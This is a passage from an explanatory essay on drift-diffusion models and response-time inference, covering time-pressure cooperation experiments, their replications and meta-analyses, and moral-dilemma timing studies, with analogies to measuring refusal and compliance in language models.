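*Errors, Fast and Slow* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2024) objects that the drift-diffusion model can accommodate either fast or slow errors after the fact but cannot predict which will occur. The paper proposes that two processes compete to determine each response, an intuitive one that is fast and consistent and a deliberative one that is slower and noisier. Errors should therefore be slow when the processes agree and fast when they conflict. In the Stroop task, where people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, the intuitive process reads the word. When "RED" appears in red ink, both processes favour the right answer, and errors come mostly from the slow one. When "BLUE" appears in red ink, the intuitive process favours the wrong answer and contributes many fast errors.

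The data mostly support this. Across 31 tasks from existing datasets, errors were significantly faster than correct answers under conflict in 23 tasks and significantly slower under agreement in 26 (both at the 5% level). As also predicted, conflict made errors more frequent in all 31 tasks and correct answers slower in 30, by the same standard.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani regard these predictions as a test for multiple processes, but a single process with a starting lean satisfies all four. A lean towards refusal agrees with the right answer on harmful requests and conflicts with it on harmless ones. In the table above, errors are slow under agreement and fast under conflict. Correct answers take 0.42 under agreement and 0.99 under conflict, and the error rate rises from 3% to 36%. An analyst who knows that training pushed the model towards refusal also doesn't have to infer the lean from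 the times afterwards.

Two processes can also produce exactly the same results as a mixture of prompts. Suppose a habit pulls towards refusal with a drift rate of 2, slower weighing moves towards the right answer at 0.5, and each decides half of the cases. On harmful requests, the results are identical to those for the mix of blatant and subtle requests, with mean times of 0.90 for errors and 0.67 for correct refusals, so no analysis of the pooled times could tell the two explanations apart. On harmless requests, the habit conflicts with the weighing, and errors become faster than correct answers, with mean times of 0.58 and 0.91.

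Some of the tasks included neutral trials, in which nothing should trigger the intuitive process. Errors on these trials were still significantly slower than correct responses in six comparisons and not significantly different in seven others. Slow errors therefore don't require a second process, even by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's own classification of the trials.

### When more deliberation barely helps

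Research on reasoning has also cast doubt on the idea that errors come from too little thought. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, report that recent results challenge the assumption that sound reasoning is slow and careful while biased reasoning is fast and intuitive. *Thinking in Vain*, the study of stereotypes and statistics mentioned earlier, offers an alternative in which a biased reasoner may deliberate as much as anyone else but accumulates distorted evidence.

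The study builds on a classic problem in which a person is picked at random from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers and described as nerdy. Many people answer that the person is probably an engineer, although the group sizes make a lawyer far more likely. An earlier account of the experiment, *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning* (Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, 2025), describes a graded version of this problem. The researchers varied the group sizes and, separately, the strength of the stereotype, which they measured with language models. For example, a question might pair bodybuilders with accountants and describe the person as "muscular" or merely "active". Each of the 151 participants answered 240 such questions quickly and rated their confidence after each one.

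Of the participants, 54% relied mainly on stereotypes, 17% relied mainly on group sizes, and 28% used both in a more balanced way. Beucler and colleagues modelled the drift rate as a weighted sum of the two kinds of information. This one signal accounted for choices, confidence and response times, without a separate process for correcting intuitive answers.

If a person weighs the evidence so badly that the drift points towards the wrong choice, wider boundaries make that choice more likely. Suppose a language model gives so much weight to the fictional framing of a harmful request that the drift rate is 0.5 towards complying. With boundaries 2 apart, it complies 73% of the time. Widening them to 3 raises harmful compliance to 82% and the mean decision time from 0.92 to 1.91. If the drift rate points towards refusal but is only 0.1, widening the boundaries from 2 to 4 quadruples the mean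 decision time and reduces harmful compliance only from 45% to 40%.

*Thinking in Vain* draws a similar conclusion about people. Its model predicts that strongly biased reasoners gain less and less accuracy from extra caution. It also predicts that they hurry through questions where more thought would help and linger over questions where it wouldn't. The researchers checked the first prediction against other reasoning experiments with 2,428 participants. Thinking longer did not substantially help highly biased people correct their errors.

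The meta-analysis is the stronger evidence that deliberation itself helps little, because the 151 participants in the other study had to answer quickly and the model of their decisions keeps their weights fixed while they decide. Deliberation that changes the weights could still help. For example, a language model might first treat a request as fiction and then notice that the story needs a working recipe, which would reverse the drift. The extra tokens would improve that decision by adding a new consideration, whereas requiring more evidence of the old kind would not.

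### What each pattern rules out

Repeated runs of one prompt, at one effort setting, narrow the possible causes:

| Cause | Errors on pooled prompts | Errors on one repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard prompts mixed | Slow | Same time as correct choices |
| Drift rate that varies between runs | Slow | Slow |
| Boundaries that narrow | Slow | Slow |
| Fixed lean towards refusal | Slow on harmful prompts, fast on harmless ones | The same |
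| Starting point that varies between runs | Fast | Fast |
| Quick guesses | Fast | Fast |
| Different effort settings mixed | Fast | Same time as correct choices |
| Two processes | Slow if they agree, fast if they conflict | The same |

Quick guesses, a varying start or mixed caution alone can't explain slow errors. If the errors are still slow when a single prompt is repeated, mixed difficulty alone can't explain them either, which leaves a varying drift rate, narrowing boundaries, a lean towards the right answer or two processes that agree. Mixed difficulty or narrowing boundaries alone can't explain fast errors, but these are compatible with guesses, a varying start, a lean towards the wrong answer or two processes in conflict. Finding that errors and correct answers take equally long rules out very little, because causes with opposite effects can cancel out. The student whose errors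 went from fast to slow as the squares became harder must have taken about as long over errors as over correct answers at some difficulty in between.

A developer who finds that harmful compliances have longer traces than correct refusals should first check whether the compliances came from harder prompts. Even if the difference persists across repeated runs of one prompt, the cause could be a lean towards refusal, in which case reducing the lean would make harmful compliances faster and more common.

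## Time-pressure experiments on cooperation and their replications

When researchers only record response times, the results can fit several explanations. They can remove some of this ambiguity by randomly assigning people to decide quickly or to wait, then comparing their choices. Psychologists and economists have run dozens of these experiments to find out whether people are generous by instinct. Early results suggested that they are. Larger experiments later found little or no effect of time pressure, and much of the dispute concerns people who missed the time limit.

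### The game and the claim

The usual test is the public goods game. In the laboratory version in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), four strangers each receive $4 and decide, once and anonymously, how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets $8. But if one player keeps the $4 while the other three contribute theirs, that player gets $10 and the others get $6. Every 2 cents contributed returns 1 cent to the giver, so a player always earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

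Many people give anyway. Rand and his co-authors explain this with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life we mostly deal with people we will meet again, who can reward or punish us, so cooperation tends to benefit us and becomes a habit. People bring the habit into the laboratory, where it costs them money. Given time to think, they notice that nobody can repay or punish them, and they give less. The hypothesis allows for people who have learned selfish habits from experience, as Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Registered Replication Report*, but in a game like this one deliberation always pushes towards self-interest. Hurrying people should therefore raise the average contribution.

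### The 2012 experiments

The 2012 paper reported ten studies. In the first, an online game with 212 participants, those who decided faster gave more. This correlation doesn't show that speed caused the giving, because people who are keen to give may decide sooner, so the researchers went on to control decision time. In Study 6, run online with 680 participants, and Study 7, run in a laboratory with students, they told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and the others to wait at least 10 seconds.

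In Study 7, students under time pressure gave an average of 58% of their $4, and students who had to wait gave 42%. The unrounded gap was 15.3 percentage points, or about 61 cents. For the 153 students in this comparison, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* (2019) reports an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.73. The effect was statistically significant, but the estimate of its size was imprecise.

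Those figures leave out everyone who didn't follow the instructions, including about half of the people under time pressure, because they took longer than 10 seconds.

### What happens when researchers drop the slow

Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, argued that dropping these people had created the result. They ran five experiments with about 2,500 participants in three countries, and none confirmed the effect.

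Excluding people who miss the time limit can create a gap between groups even when the limit changes nobody's contribution. Suppose two groups of 100 people would each give 50% of their money on average, however long they had. In the delay group, everyone waits as instructed, and the average is 50%. In the pressure group, 40 people miss the limit, and they give 35% on average. The other 60 must then average 60% for the whole group to average 50%. If the researcher drops the 40 latecomers, the pressure group appears to give 10 percentage points more than the delay group.

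Excluding participants who missed the deadline undoes the balance that random assignment created between the two groups. The delay group also contains about 40 slow and less generous people, but they stay in because they had no trouble waiting 10 seconds. A fair comparison would drop them too, but nobody can identify them. A researcher who capped a model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and discarded the traces that ran over would introduce the same bias.

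The size and direction of the bias depend on who is slow. In the 2012 data, slow people gave less. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* (2020), a meta-analysis of 5,232 participants, found that this pattern held for people who care about others' payoffs and reversed for individualists, who were quick to keep their money. In a sample made up mostly of individualists, excluding people who answered too late could make time pressure appear to reduce giving.

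The remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone according to the instruction they received, whether or not they followed it. With everyone included, students in Study 7 gave 49.4% under pressure and 40.8% with a delay. The gap falls to 8.6 points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 19, so chance could explain it.

Even so, the original data slightly favour Rand's interpretation, though the study was too small for this to be strong evidence. If half of the pressured students were late, the late ones must have given about 41%, almost the same as the delay group. We would expect that if pressure made the students who met the limit more generous and didn't affect the rest. If selection alone explained the result, the late students should have given less than the delay group, as in the example of the two groups of 100.

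In *Rand et al. reply* (2013), Rand, Greene and Nowak reanalysed both studies as their critics had suggested and maintained that the effect was real. With all participants included, neither study showed a significant effect alone, but the two combined did. The reply also cited a pooled analysis of 15 studies with 6,910 decisions, which again found more cooperation under time pressure.

Rand later defended the exclusions by arguing that meeting the time limit did not correlate with anything the researchers had measured about the participants. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, checked this against data that Rand and others had published in 2014. They found that people who met the limit differed from those who did not. They also point out that finding no measured differences would not have justified the exclusions, because people can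 differ in ways that nobody measured.

### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

Bouwmeester and Verkoeijen then organised a much larger replication of Study 7. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries registered their plans in advance and tested 3,596 people, mostly students. Rand supplied the original materials, advised on the protocol and suggested adding an on-screen timer. The main planned analysis compared all participants, and secondary analyses excluded some of them.

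| Participants included | Number | Extra giving under pressure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Those new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Those who understood the payoffs | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Those who kept to the time limit | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Those who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

Among all participants, the difference was close to zero, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. Estimates from individual laboratories ranged from −9.4 to 7.9, about as much variation as chance would produce. The positive effect appeared only when the analysis excluded participants who broke the time limit. Of those under pressure, 65.9% did so, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait.

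At a laboratory in Copenhagen, excluding participants who disobeyed the timing instructions reversed the result. The 107 students under time pressure gave 53.5% on average, 7.5 points less than the 61% given by the 109 students with a delay. Only 42 of the 107 met the time limit. They gave 73.3% on average, so the other 65 must have given about 41%. When the researchers dropped everyone who had disobeyed, the hurried students gave 13.3 points more than the delayed students.

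Bouwmeester and colleagues argue that the 10-point gap among obedient participants could be a real effect only if pressure had a strange effect on everyone else. Roughly a third of the pressured group met the time limit. If pressure raised their giving by 10.37 points and the average effect for the whole group was −0.37, it must have lowered the giving of the other two-thirds by about 6 points. Pressure would have had to make people who failed to hurry more calculating than they would have been if told to stop and think. The researchers accept that this is possible but know of no evidence for it, and they consider selection the simpler explanation.

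Including participants who disobeyed the time instructions can also be a problem. If nobody had obeyed, both groups would have done the same thing, and a difference of zero would not be evidence about the effect of time pressure. But in 20 of the 21 laboratories, participants under pressure took between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds on average, while those told to wait took between 22 and 34. Many people missed the limit by only a few seconds and still decided much faster than they otherwise would have. The exception was Allahabad in India, where both groups averaged more than 40 seconds. Excluding that laboratory does not change the overall pattern.

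A standard correction for low compliance gives a rough estimate of the effect on people who decided quickly because they were told to. The instruction to hurry raised the share of people who decided within 10 seconds from 7.5% to 34.1%, an increase of 26.6 percentage points. If it affected only the people it moved under the limit, their average change would be the overall difference divided by 0.266, or −1.4 points, with a range from about −10 to 7. This rules out a positive effect of 10 or 15 points, but not one of 5.

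According to Medical Xpress (2017), Rand said in his published reply that the outcome could reflect either a causal effect or selection bias. He has also argued that so many studies find no effect because non-compliance is widespread, and that better designs should find larger effects. Kvarven and colleagues tested that prediction by comparing compliance with effect size across the experiments in their meta-analysis. Studies with higher compliance did not have significantly larger effects, either overall or among time-pressure studies alone. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that deliberately varied compliance, since the studies differed in many other ways, but it gives little reason to expect that better compliance would produce larger effects.

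### Haste or confusion

Time pressure may also stop people from working out how their choices affect their payoffs. A player who wrongly believes that contributing maximises their own income will contribute for selfish reasons. If haste makes this mistake more common, contributions will rise under pressure even if people have no instinct to be generous. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, raise this possibility and connect the time-pressure studies to earlier research on how much cooperation in public goods games comes from confusion.

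Confusion could also hide a real effect, because someone who still misunderstands the payoffs after a long wait has no reason to turn selfish on reflection. Including such people would shrink the difference between the groups. More than a third of the participants in the 21 laboratories failed the comprehension questions, but the effect remained close to zero among those who passed. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* likewise reports no significant effect of time pressure, with or without the participants who misunderstood the game.

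The strongest result in Rand's favour comes from *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018), which was designed to deal with both non-compliance and confusion. The study adapted the online experiment from Study 6. Participants received the original short instructions, a longer explanation, or an interactive tool for learning how the payoffs worked. They then made their contribution either under time pressure or after a delay, and answered seven questions about the game, again either under pressure or after a delay. Because the researchers assigned the timing of the two stages separately, they could check whether time pressure impaired understanding.

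Isler and his co-authors, who were independent of Rand's group, found more cooperation under time pressure. None of the 12 earlier independent studies they counted had found the effect. Their result is worth taking seriously because their study was better designed, but it would be more persuasive if other groups had repeated it with samples as large as the multi-laboratory replication's.

Another possible explanation is that hurried people do what they think the experimenter expects. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014) reports an experiment that presented the game as a competition, which players could win only by not contributing. People under time pressure still gave more than people told to think. This is evidence against the idea that they were following the norms of the situation, although the paper includes the caveat that excluding participants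 can undermine causal conclusions.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, so they should be able to detect effects too small for any one experiment. But researchers have reached different conclusions about cooperation because they made different choices about whom to include, which games are comparable, and what counts as making people more intuitive.

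*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Some studies used time pressure to promote intuition, and others used different methods. Rand distinguished pure cooperation, which never increases a person's own payoff, from strategic cooperation, which can. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation reduces only pure cooperation, because people who deliberate will still cooperate when it benefits them. Rand's main estimate, which excluded participants who didn't comply, was that promoting intuition raised cooperation by about 6.1 percentage points. With everyone included, the increase was about 4.2 points.

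Time pressure had a much smaller effect than these totals suggest. Among the time-pressure studies in Rand's meta-analysis, the effect was 4.3 points for participants who complied and 1.3 points when all participants were included. Even the most favourable summary of the evidence therefore gave little support to the idea that hurrying people makes them noticeably more generous.

Kvarven and colleagues, who include Tinghög, updated the analysis to 82 experiments with 29,315 participants. Twenty-one of the additions came from the multi-laboratory replication. They included everyone regardless of compliance, and found an overall effect of 2.2 points, which was statistically significant. But the experiments varied widely, from about −9 to 32 points, so the researchers separated them by method:

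| Method of promoting intuition | Estimated increase in cooperation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tiring people with another task beforehand | 0.4 |
| Time pressure | 0.6 |
| Occupying people with another task while they decide | 1.3 |
| Having people recall a time when intuition served them well | 1.8 |
| Other prompts, such as instructions in a foreign language | 3.2 |
| Telling people to rely on emotion over reason | 15.5 |

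Only six experiments used the emotion instruction. Without them, the overall effect fell to 1 point and was no longer significant, and most of the variation between experiments disappeared. Most likely, people heard "follow your heart" as a request to be nice, which an instruction to answer within 10 seconds doesn't imply. The emotion instruction may instead be the only method that makes people more intuitive, but the social heuristics hypothesis doesn't explain why it would work when the others fail. Either way, these six experiments did not manipulate speed, so they can't support a claim about fast decisions.

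Rand responded with an updated meta-analysis in 2019. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues got a null result because they left out games in which players move in turn. Their main analysis covered only one-shot games in which everyone chooses at the same time, while Rand had also counted second moves in trust games and the last rounds of repeated games. But Kvarven and colleagues had also tested adding those decisions, and with the emotion experiments excluded, the effect stayed very small and insignificant in every version. The choice of games therefore explains little of the disagreement. The emotion experiments, the treatment of non-compliers and the 21 new replications explain more.

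Publication bias could also have inflated the early estimates. If journals accept striking results more readily, a meta-analysis will include too many of them. Rand found no sign of this with three standard tests, including one that checks whether smaller studies report larger effects. Such tests can miss modest bias, and they aren't designed to detect a flaw that many studies share, such as excluding participants who responded too late. Kvarven and colleagues pooled only preregistered experiments, which were planned in advance, and found an effect of 0.8 points that was not significant. They also note that the overall estimate fell as replications accumulated, which often happens when bias has inflated an early finding.

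An effect of about 1 point could still be real, but by one calculation, a single study would need at least 50,176 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few experiments on cooperation are nearly that large. A typical study that finds a significant effect will therefore greatly overestimate it, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance in a small sample.

Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow*, combined 60 experiments on giving, with 12,574 participants in total. About two-thirds of the experiments used dictator games, in which one person divides money with someone who has no say, and the rest used donations to charity. Dictator games leave less room for confusion than public goods games because the payoffs are easy to grasp and nobody else's decision matters. Promoting intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations, with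 a confidence interval from −0.070 to 0.041, and time pressure alone changed it by −0.034. Neither effect was statistically significant.

Fromell and colleagues' result counts against the broad view that people are more generous when they don't have time to think. It does not directly contradict Rand's result, because sharing money with a passive stranger is different from cooperating with a group. Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) had proposed a narrower view for dictator games, that intuition favours altruism in women but not in men, because society expects women to be altruistic and punishes them when they aren't. With much more data, Fromell and colleagues found that intuition had slightly negative effects on altruism in both sexes, with no significant difference between them.

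An average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Thirteen of the 60 experiments had significant results, eight negative and five positive, whereas chance alone would produce about three if no method had an effect. Some of the effects may therefore be real, or researchers may have selected which results to report. Fromell and colleagues looked for factors that might explain the differences, including the size of the stakes, the country and the type of participant. The only factor that seemed as if it might matter was whether the choice was framed as giving money or taking it, and the evidence for that was mixed.

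### What controlling time can reveal

A properly analysed time-pressure experiment can show whether being told to hurry changes how much people give, which recorded decision times cannot. Everyone in the 21 laboratories played the same game, so fast and slow decisions did not come from easy and hard problems. The computer assigned the instructions at random, so generous people were about equally common in both groups. A difference in giving between the full groups would therefore have been an effect of the instruction to hurry. There was no such difference, so whatever people thought about in the extra seconds did not make them much more selfish on average.

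Treating hurried answers as intuitive assumes that people who answer within 10 seconds haven't deliberated. Myrseth and Wollbrant, two economists critical of the hypothesis, found that the vast majority of responses in Rand's experiments took longer than four seconds, even under time pressure, which is long enough for some reasoning. Participants could also read the instructions at leisure before the clock started, so they could have deliberated and chosen an amount by then.

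Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, therefore applied much stronger pressure, and in a separate experiment tired people out before they decided. Both made people less cooperative. Capraro and Cococcioni conclude that the first impulse is selfish and that cooperation emerges after a little thought. If they are right, some people given a 10-second limit could decide before that change and others after it. The result would then depend on where the experimenter set the limit, since no cut-off marks the point at which intuition ends.

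Time pressure could have a clear effect on cooperation even if people used only one kind of thinking. In the drift-diffusion model, hurrying someone moves the boundaries closer together, which makes choices more random. Suppose people either give everything or keep everything, and 70% have evidence for giving while the other 30% have equally strong evidence for keeping. With the fair judge's settings from the earlier examples, each person follows their own evidence 88% of the time, and 65% of all choices are to give. If pressure halves the distance between the boundaries, people follow their evidence only 73% of the time, and giving falls to 59%.

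This drop occurs only because people have less time to gather evidence. If the proportions are reversed, so that only 30% have evidence favouring giving, the same pressure raises giving from 35% to 41%, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. With an even split, it has no effect. Nobody in these examples has an instinct that differs from their considered view, so the drop does not show that people are selfish by instinct and generous on reflection.

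Measuring people's generosity beforehand would help to distinguish these explanations. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, hurrying should never make people less generous in a one-shot game, because deliberation only pushes them towards self-interest. If hurrying only narrows the boundaries, it should reduce giving among people inclined to give and increase it among people inclined to keep their money. Fromell and colleagues describe another proposal, in which generous people are instinctively generous and selfish people instinctively selfish, so time pressure would make generous people give more and selfish people give less. An average effect of zero is compatible with either of the last two explanations, because the two groups' changes could cancel out.

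## Why response times alone misled studies of generosity and morality

In many studies of generosity, researchers let participants decide at their own pace, compared the times of generous and selfish choices, and concluded that the faster kind was intuitive. This is reverse inference from response times, because it reasons backwards from a short time to one possible cause. People also choose quickly when the choice is easy, or when they are careless and haven't worked out what the options are.

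### How the price of generosity changes its speed

If an experimenter offers people a series of choices between fine ales and cheap bourbons, most will quickly pick the ale. If a second experimenter offers cheap ales and fine bourbons, most will quickly pick the bourbon. Krajbich and colleagues use this example to show how two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about people's intuitions when only the options they offer differ.

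The same problem appeared in real data. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, one of which always gave the chooser more and the stranger less. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but this difference alone doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive. Generosity was often expensive in this experiment, and participants chose selfishly 64% of the time. The more often a person did so, the longer their generous choices took compared with their selfish ones. People who chose each option about half the time had almost no gap.

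Krajbich and colleagues then estimated how much each participant valued the stranger's money, and used this to calculate how much better one option was for the participant in each trial. After controlling for this difference, they found no sign that either kind of choice was faster. With only 25 participants, they could have missed a small gap, but they got the same result with 41 people choosing between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. In the full experiment, where people took the immediate money 53% of the time, the two choices took about equally long. When they analyzed only 140 of the 216 trials, selected to make the immediate money more attractive, taking it was significantly faster.

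Their most direct test used the public goods game. Each player had 40 units, and each unit contributed paid a fixed return to all four players. With a return of 0.9, contributing everything cost a player 4 units and gave the other three 36 each. With a return of 0.3, it cost 28 units and gave the others only 12 each. The same 175 people played at three levels of return:

| Return per unit | Average contribution | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
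|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster players gave less than slower players when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. If giving were the fast, intuitive response, the faster half should have given more in every row. The middle row uses the return from Rand's 2012 experiments, in which faster players gave more. Krajbich and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that Rand's participants gave slightly more than half of their money on average, while their own participants gave slightly less. This is plausible, but the middle row is weak evidence for it, because neither the difference between the halves nor the shortfall from 50% was statistically significant. In the top and bottom rows, the halves differed significantly, in opposite directions.

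The mix of test prompts can produce the same artefact in a language model. Suppose a model has the fair judge's boundaries from the earlier examples, with no lean either way. It receives 500 blatantly harmful requests, with a drift rate of 2 towards refusing, and 500 harmless requests that look suspicious, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards complying. It refuses 625 requests in a mean time of 0.58 and complies with 375 in a mean time of 0.91, so refusal looks like a reflex. If the harmful requests were subtle and the harmless ones obvious, the figures would swap and compliance would look like the reflex, even though the model is the same.

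### Why middling choices are slow

Rand himself soon rejected the inference from self-paced times. *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015) reports three studies in which extremely selfish or extremely cooperative people decided faster than people in between. *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018) shows the same pattern in the pooled decisions of 1,454 people.

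Earlier studies found correlations between response time and generosity in both directions because the fast group's average depends on how many of its members give everything and how many give nothing. Suppose 40 people give everything and 20 give nothing, all quickly, while another 40 give half after a long time. The fast group gives 67% on average and the slow group 50%, so generosity looks intuitive. If instead 20 people give everything quickly and 40 give nothing, the fast group's average falls to 33% and selfishness looks intuitive.

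Evans and his co-authors attribute the slow choices to conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate. An intermediate contribution might also be slow because the player has to settle on an amount. But when the researchers made people more conflicted, decisions took longer and more of them were intermediate, which supports their explanation. In two further studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition raised cooperation but didn't make choices more extreme or reduce feelings of conflict. If the extreme choices had been fast because they were intuitive, encouraging intuition should have produced more of them.

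Language models can give responses between refusal and compliance too, such as general safety information instead of the instructions a user wanted. If these responses have the longest traces, they will make either refusal or compliance look slow, depending on which one a researcher counts them as.

### When mistakes look like generosity

In the standard public goods game, the most profitable choice is to give nothing, so anyone who misjudges it gives something and can look generous. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed a version in which they could tell mistakes from generosity. Each member of a four-person group received $10 and chose how much to contribute. The most profitable contribution for the individual was $3 in one treatment and $7 in the other, while the best contribution for the group was $9 in both. Anyone who gave less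 than the individually most profitable amount reduced everybody's earnings, including their own, which neither a selfish person nor a generous one has a reason to do.

The 160 participants decided at their own pace, and the researchers divided them at the median time of 41.5 seconds:

| | Average contribution when $3 pays best | Average contribution when $7 pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Faster half | $5.54 | $6.08 |
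| Slower half | $4.56 | $7.05 |

In the first treatment, fast people gave more than slow people, as in Rand's game, but in the second they gave less. The slower half responded strongly to the change in payoffs, while the faster half's average did not differ significantly between treatments. Someone who picked an amount at random would give $5 on average, which looks generous when $3 pays best and stingy when $7 does. Many fast participants probably weren't choosing entirely at random, but 73% of the 33 contributions that hurt everybody came from the faster half.

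Recalde and colleagues also imposed a 35-second limit on some participants and made others wait that long. Anyone who missed the limit earned nothing, and only 5 of 80 missed it, so this experiment largely avoided the non-compliance that undermined earlier time-pressure studies. Hurried people gave similar amounts whether the most profitable contribution was $3 or $7 ($5.85 and $5.55), while people who had to wait gave $5.43 and $7.38. Controlling response time therefore doesn't remove the problem if a mistaken contribution looks the same as a generous one.

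The payoff tables were harder to read than the rules of an ordinary public goods game, which may have made mistakes more common. But the pattern also appeared in a simpler game where giving everything was best for both the player and the group. Practice reduced the mistakes. Over ten more rounds of the original games, average contributions fell towards $3 in one treatment and rose towards $7 in the other.

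A safety test with only harmful requests has the same flaw as the standard game, since every mistake is a harmful compliance. If a model's shortest traces are its most careless ones, it will seem to help on impulse in this test, but to refuse on impulse in a test with only harmless requests.

### The same error in moral psychology

Psychologists who study moral judgment made a similar mistake with sets of dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing him. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, and most people approve. Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed in 2001 that an automatic emotional response causes the disapproval of pushing the man, while controlled reasoning leads to utilitarian judgments,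 in which people approve of killing one person to save several.

The response times seemed to support this theory. In dilemmas like the footbridge, which the researchers called personal, people took longer to approve of the harm than to disapprove of it. In other dilemmas, the two judgments took about equally long. The researchers inferred that people who approved of a personal harm had needed extra time to override their emotional response.

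McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data dilemma by dilemma in 2009. When they removed the dilemmas where fewer than 5% of participants approved of the action, the difference disappeared (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011, *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*). The removed dilemmas described harm with no compelling justification, and nearly everyone condemned it quickly.

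Suppose, for example, that people split evenly on five real dilemmas and take 7 seconds whichever way they decide. In five other cases, of pointless harm, everyone disapproves within 4 seconds. Approval then takes 7 seconds on average and disapproval only 5, even though the two take equally long on each dilemma, because two-thirds of the disapproving judgments come from the easy cases.

In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the original response-time result was an artefact but defended the theory with other evidence, such as the finding that patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion make more utilitarian judgments. In a newer experiment by Greene and colleagues, a distracting second task slowed utilitarian judgments but not the opposing ones. This is better evidence than self-paced response times because the researchers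 changed the conditions of the decision and used only dilemmas that divided people.

The same experiment had a result that fits the critics' account. Without the distraction, people who often made utilitarian judgments made them faster than non-utilitarian ones, while people who seldom made them were slower at them. Greene suggests that an additional process may speed up the first group. A simpler explanation is that everyone is faster at the judgment they usually prefer, as Krajbich and colleagues found with selfish and generous choices.

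Moore and colleagues tried to strengthen the response-time evidence with better materials, using 24 scenarios that each had a personal and an impersonal version differing in length by at most two words. The personal versions took less time overall, as the theory predicts. In these versions, approving usually took about as long as disapproving, but more of the approvals were very slow, which Moore and colleagues attribute to conflict. The matching rules out differences between the scenarios as an explanation for the faster personal judgments, but it doesn't control for differences between people, so the slow approvals may have come from those who rarely approve.

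Baron and Gürçay (2017) accounted for differences between people and between dilemmas in a meta-analysis of 26 data sets. They estimated each participant's tendency to make utilitarian judgments and each dilemma's tendency to discourage them, then compared response times where the two balanced and a person was equally likely to judge either way. If utilitarian judgments came from correcting an initial intuition, they should still have taken longer at that point, but they took the same time on average. This is strong evidence against a theory in which reasoning overrides an earlier emotional response, but it doesn't rule out every theory with two processes.

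In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) reply to Krajbich and colleagues. They agree that a short response time doesn't make a response intuitive, but point out that many dual-process theories don't label responses by their speed. Some predict that conflict between two initial answers triggers deliberation. In one experiment, people who judged someone's profession by a stereotype took about 5 seconds longer when the group sizes pointed to a different answer. This compares the same answer with and without conflict, so it doesn't rely on speed to label answers as intuitive. Pennycook and colleagues concede that a single accumulation process also predicts slower choices under conflict, but argue that it has trouble explaining finer patterns. For instance, when the group sizes were more extreme, people took longer to give stereotyped answers but not answers based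 on the group sizes.

### Measuring preferences with time

Response times can reveal how strongly someone prefers an option, even though they can't identify intuition. When everybody picks the same option, choices alone don't show how people's preferences differ. In the 2019 study introduced earlier, Konovalov and Krajbich could still rank such people by their response times and use the ranking to predict their choices in other problems.

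Response times can even show that the option someone chooses more often is not the one they value more on average. Suppose an apple is worth 1 more than a pear to someone on 60% of days, and the pear is worth 3 more on the other 40%. They choose the apple more often, but the pear is worth 0.6 more to them on average. If larger differences in value always produced faster choices, their response times would reveal this, because they would choose the apple slowly and the pear quickly. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) derive conditions under which choices and response times together identify the preferred option, without any assumption about how tastes fluctuate.

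Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, give a formula for the strength of preference, which the model represents by the drift rate. If a person picks the more popular option with probability p at every decision time, and the noise is 1, the formula becomes

drift rate = √[(2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2 × mean decision time)]

The formula gives the correct drift rates for the fair judge (1), the near-certain judge (2) and the coin toss (0), which have the same mean time but different choice shares.

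Fudenberg and colleagues also provide a check on the model. Once an analyst has estimated the drift rate and the boundaries, the model predicts the whole distribution of decision times. If the observed times don't fit that distribution, the estimates can't be trusted. Matching the mean time and the mean choice probability isn't enough, because a model with constant boundaries can always do that. With several options, the drift rates must also add up. If the drift between A and B is 1 and between B and C is 0.5, the drift between A and C should be 1.5.

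### Finding a starting lean in untimed choices

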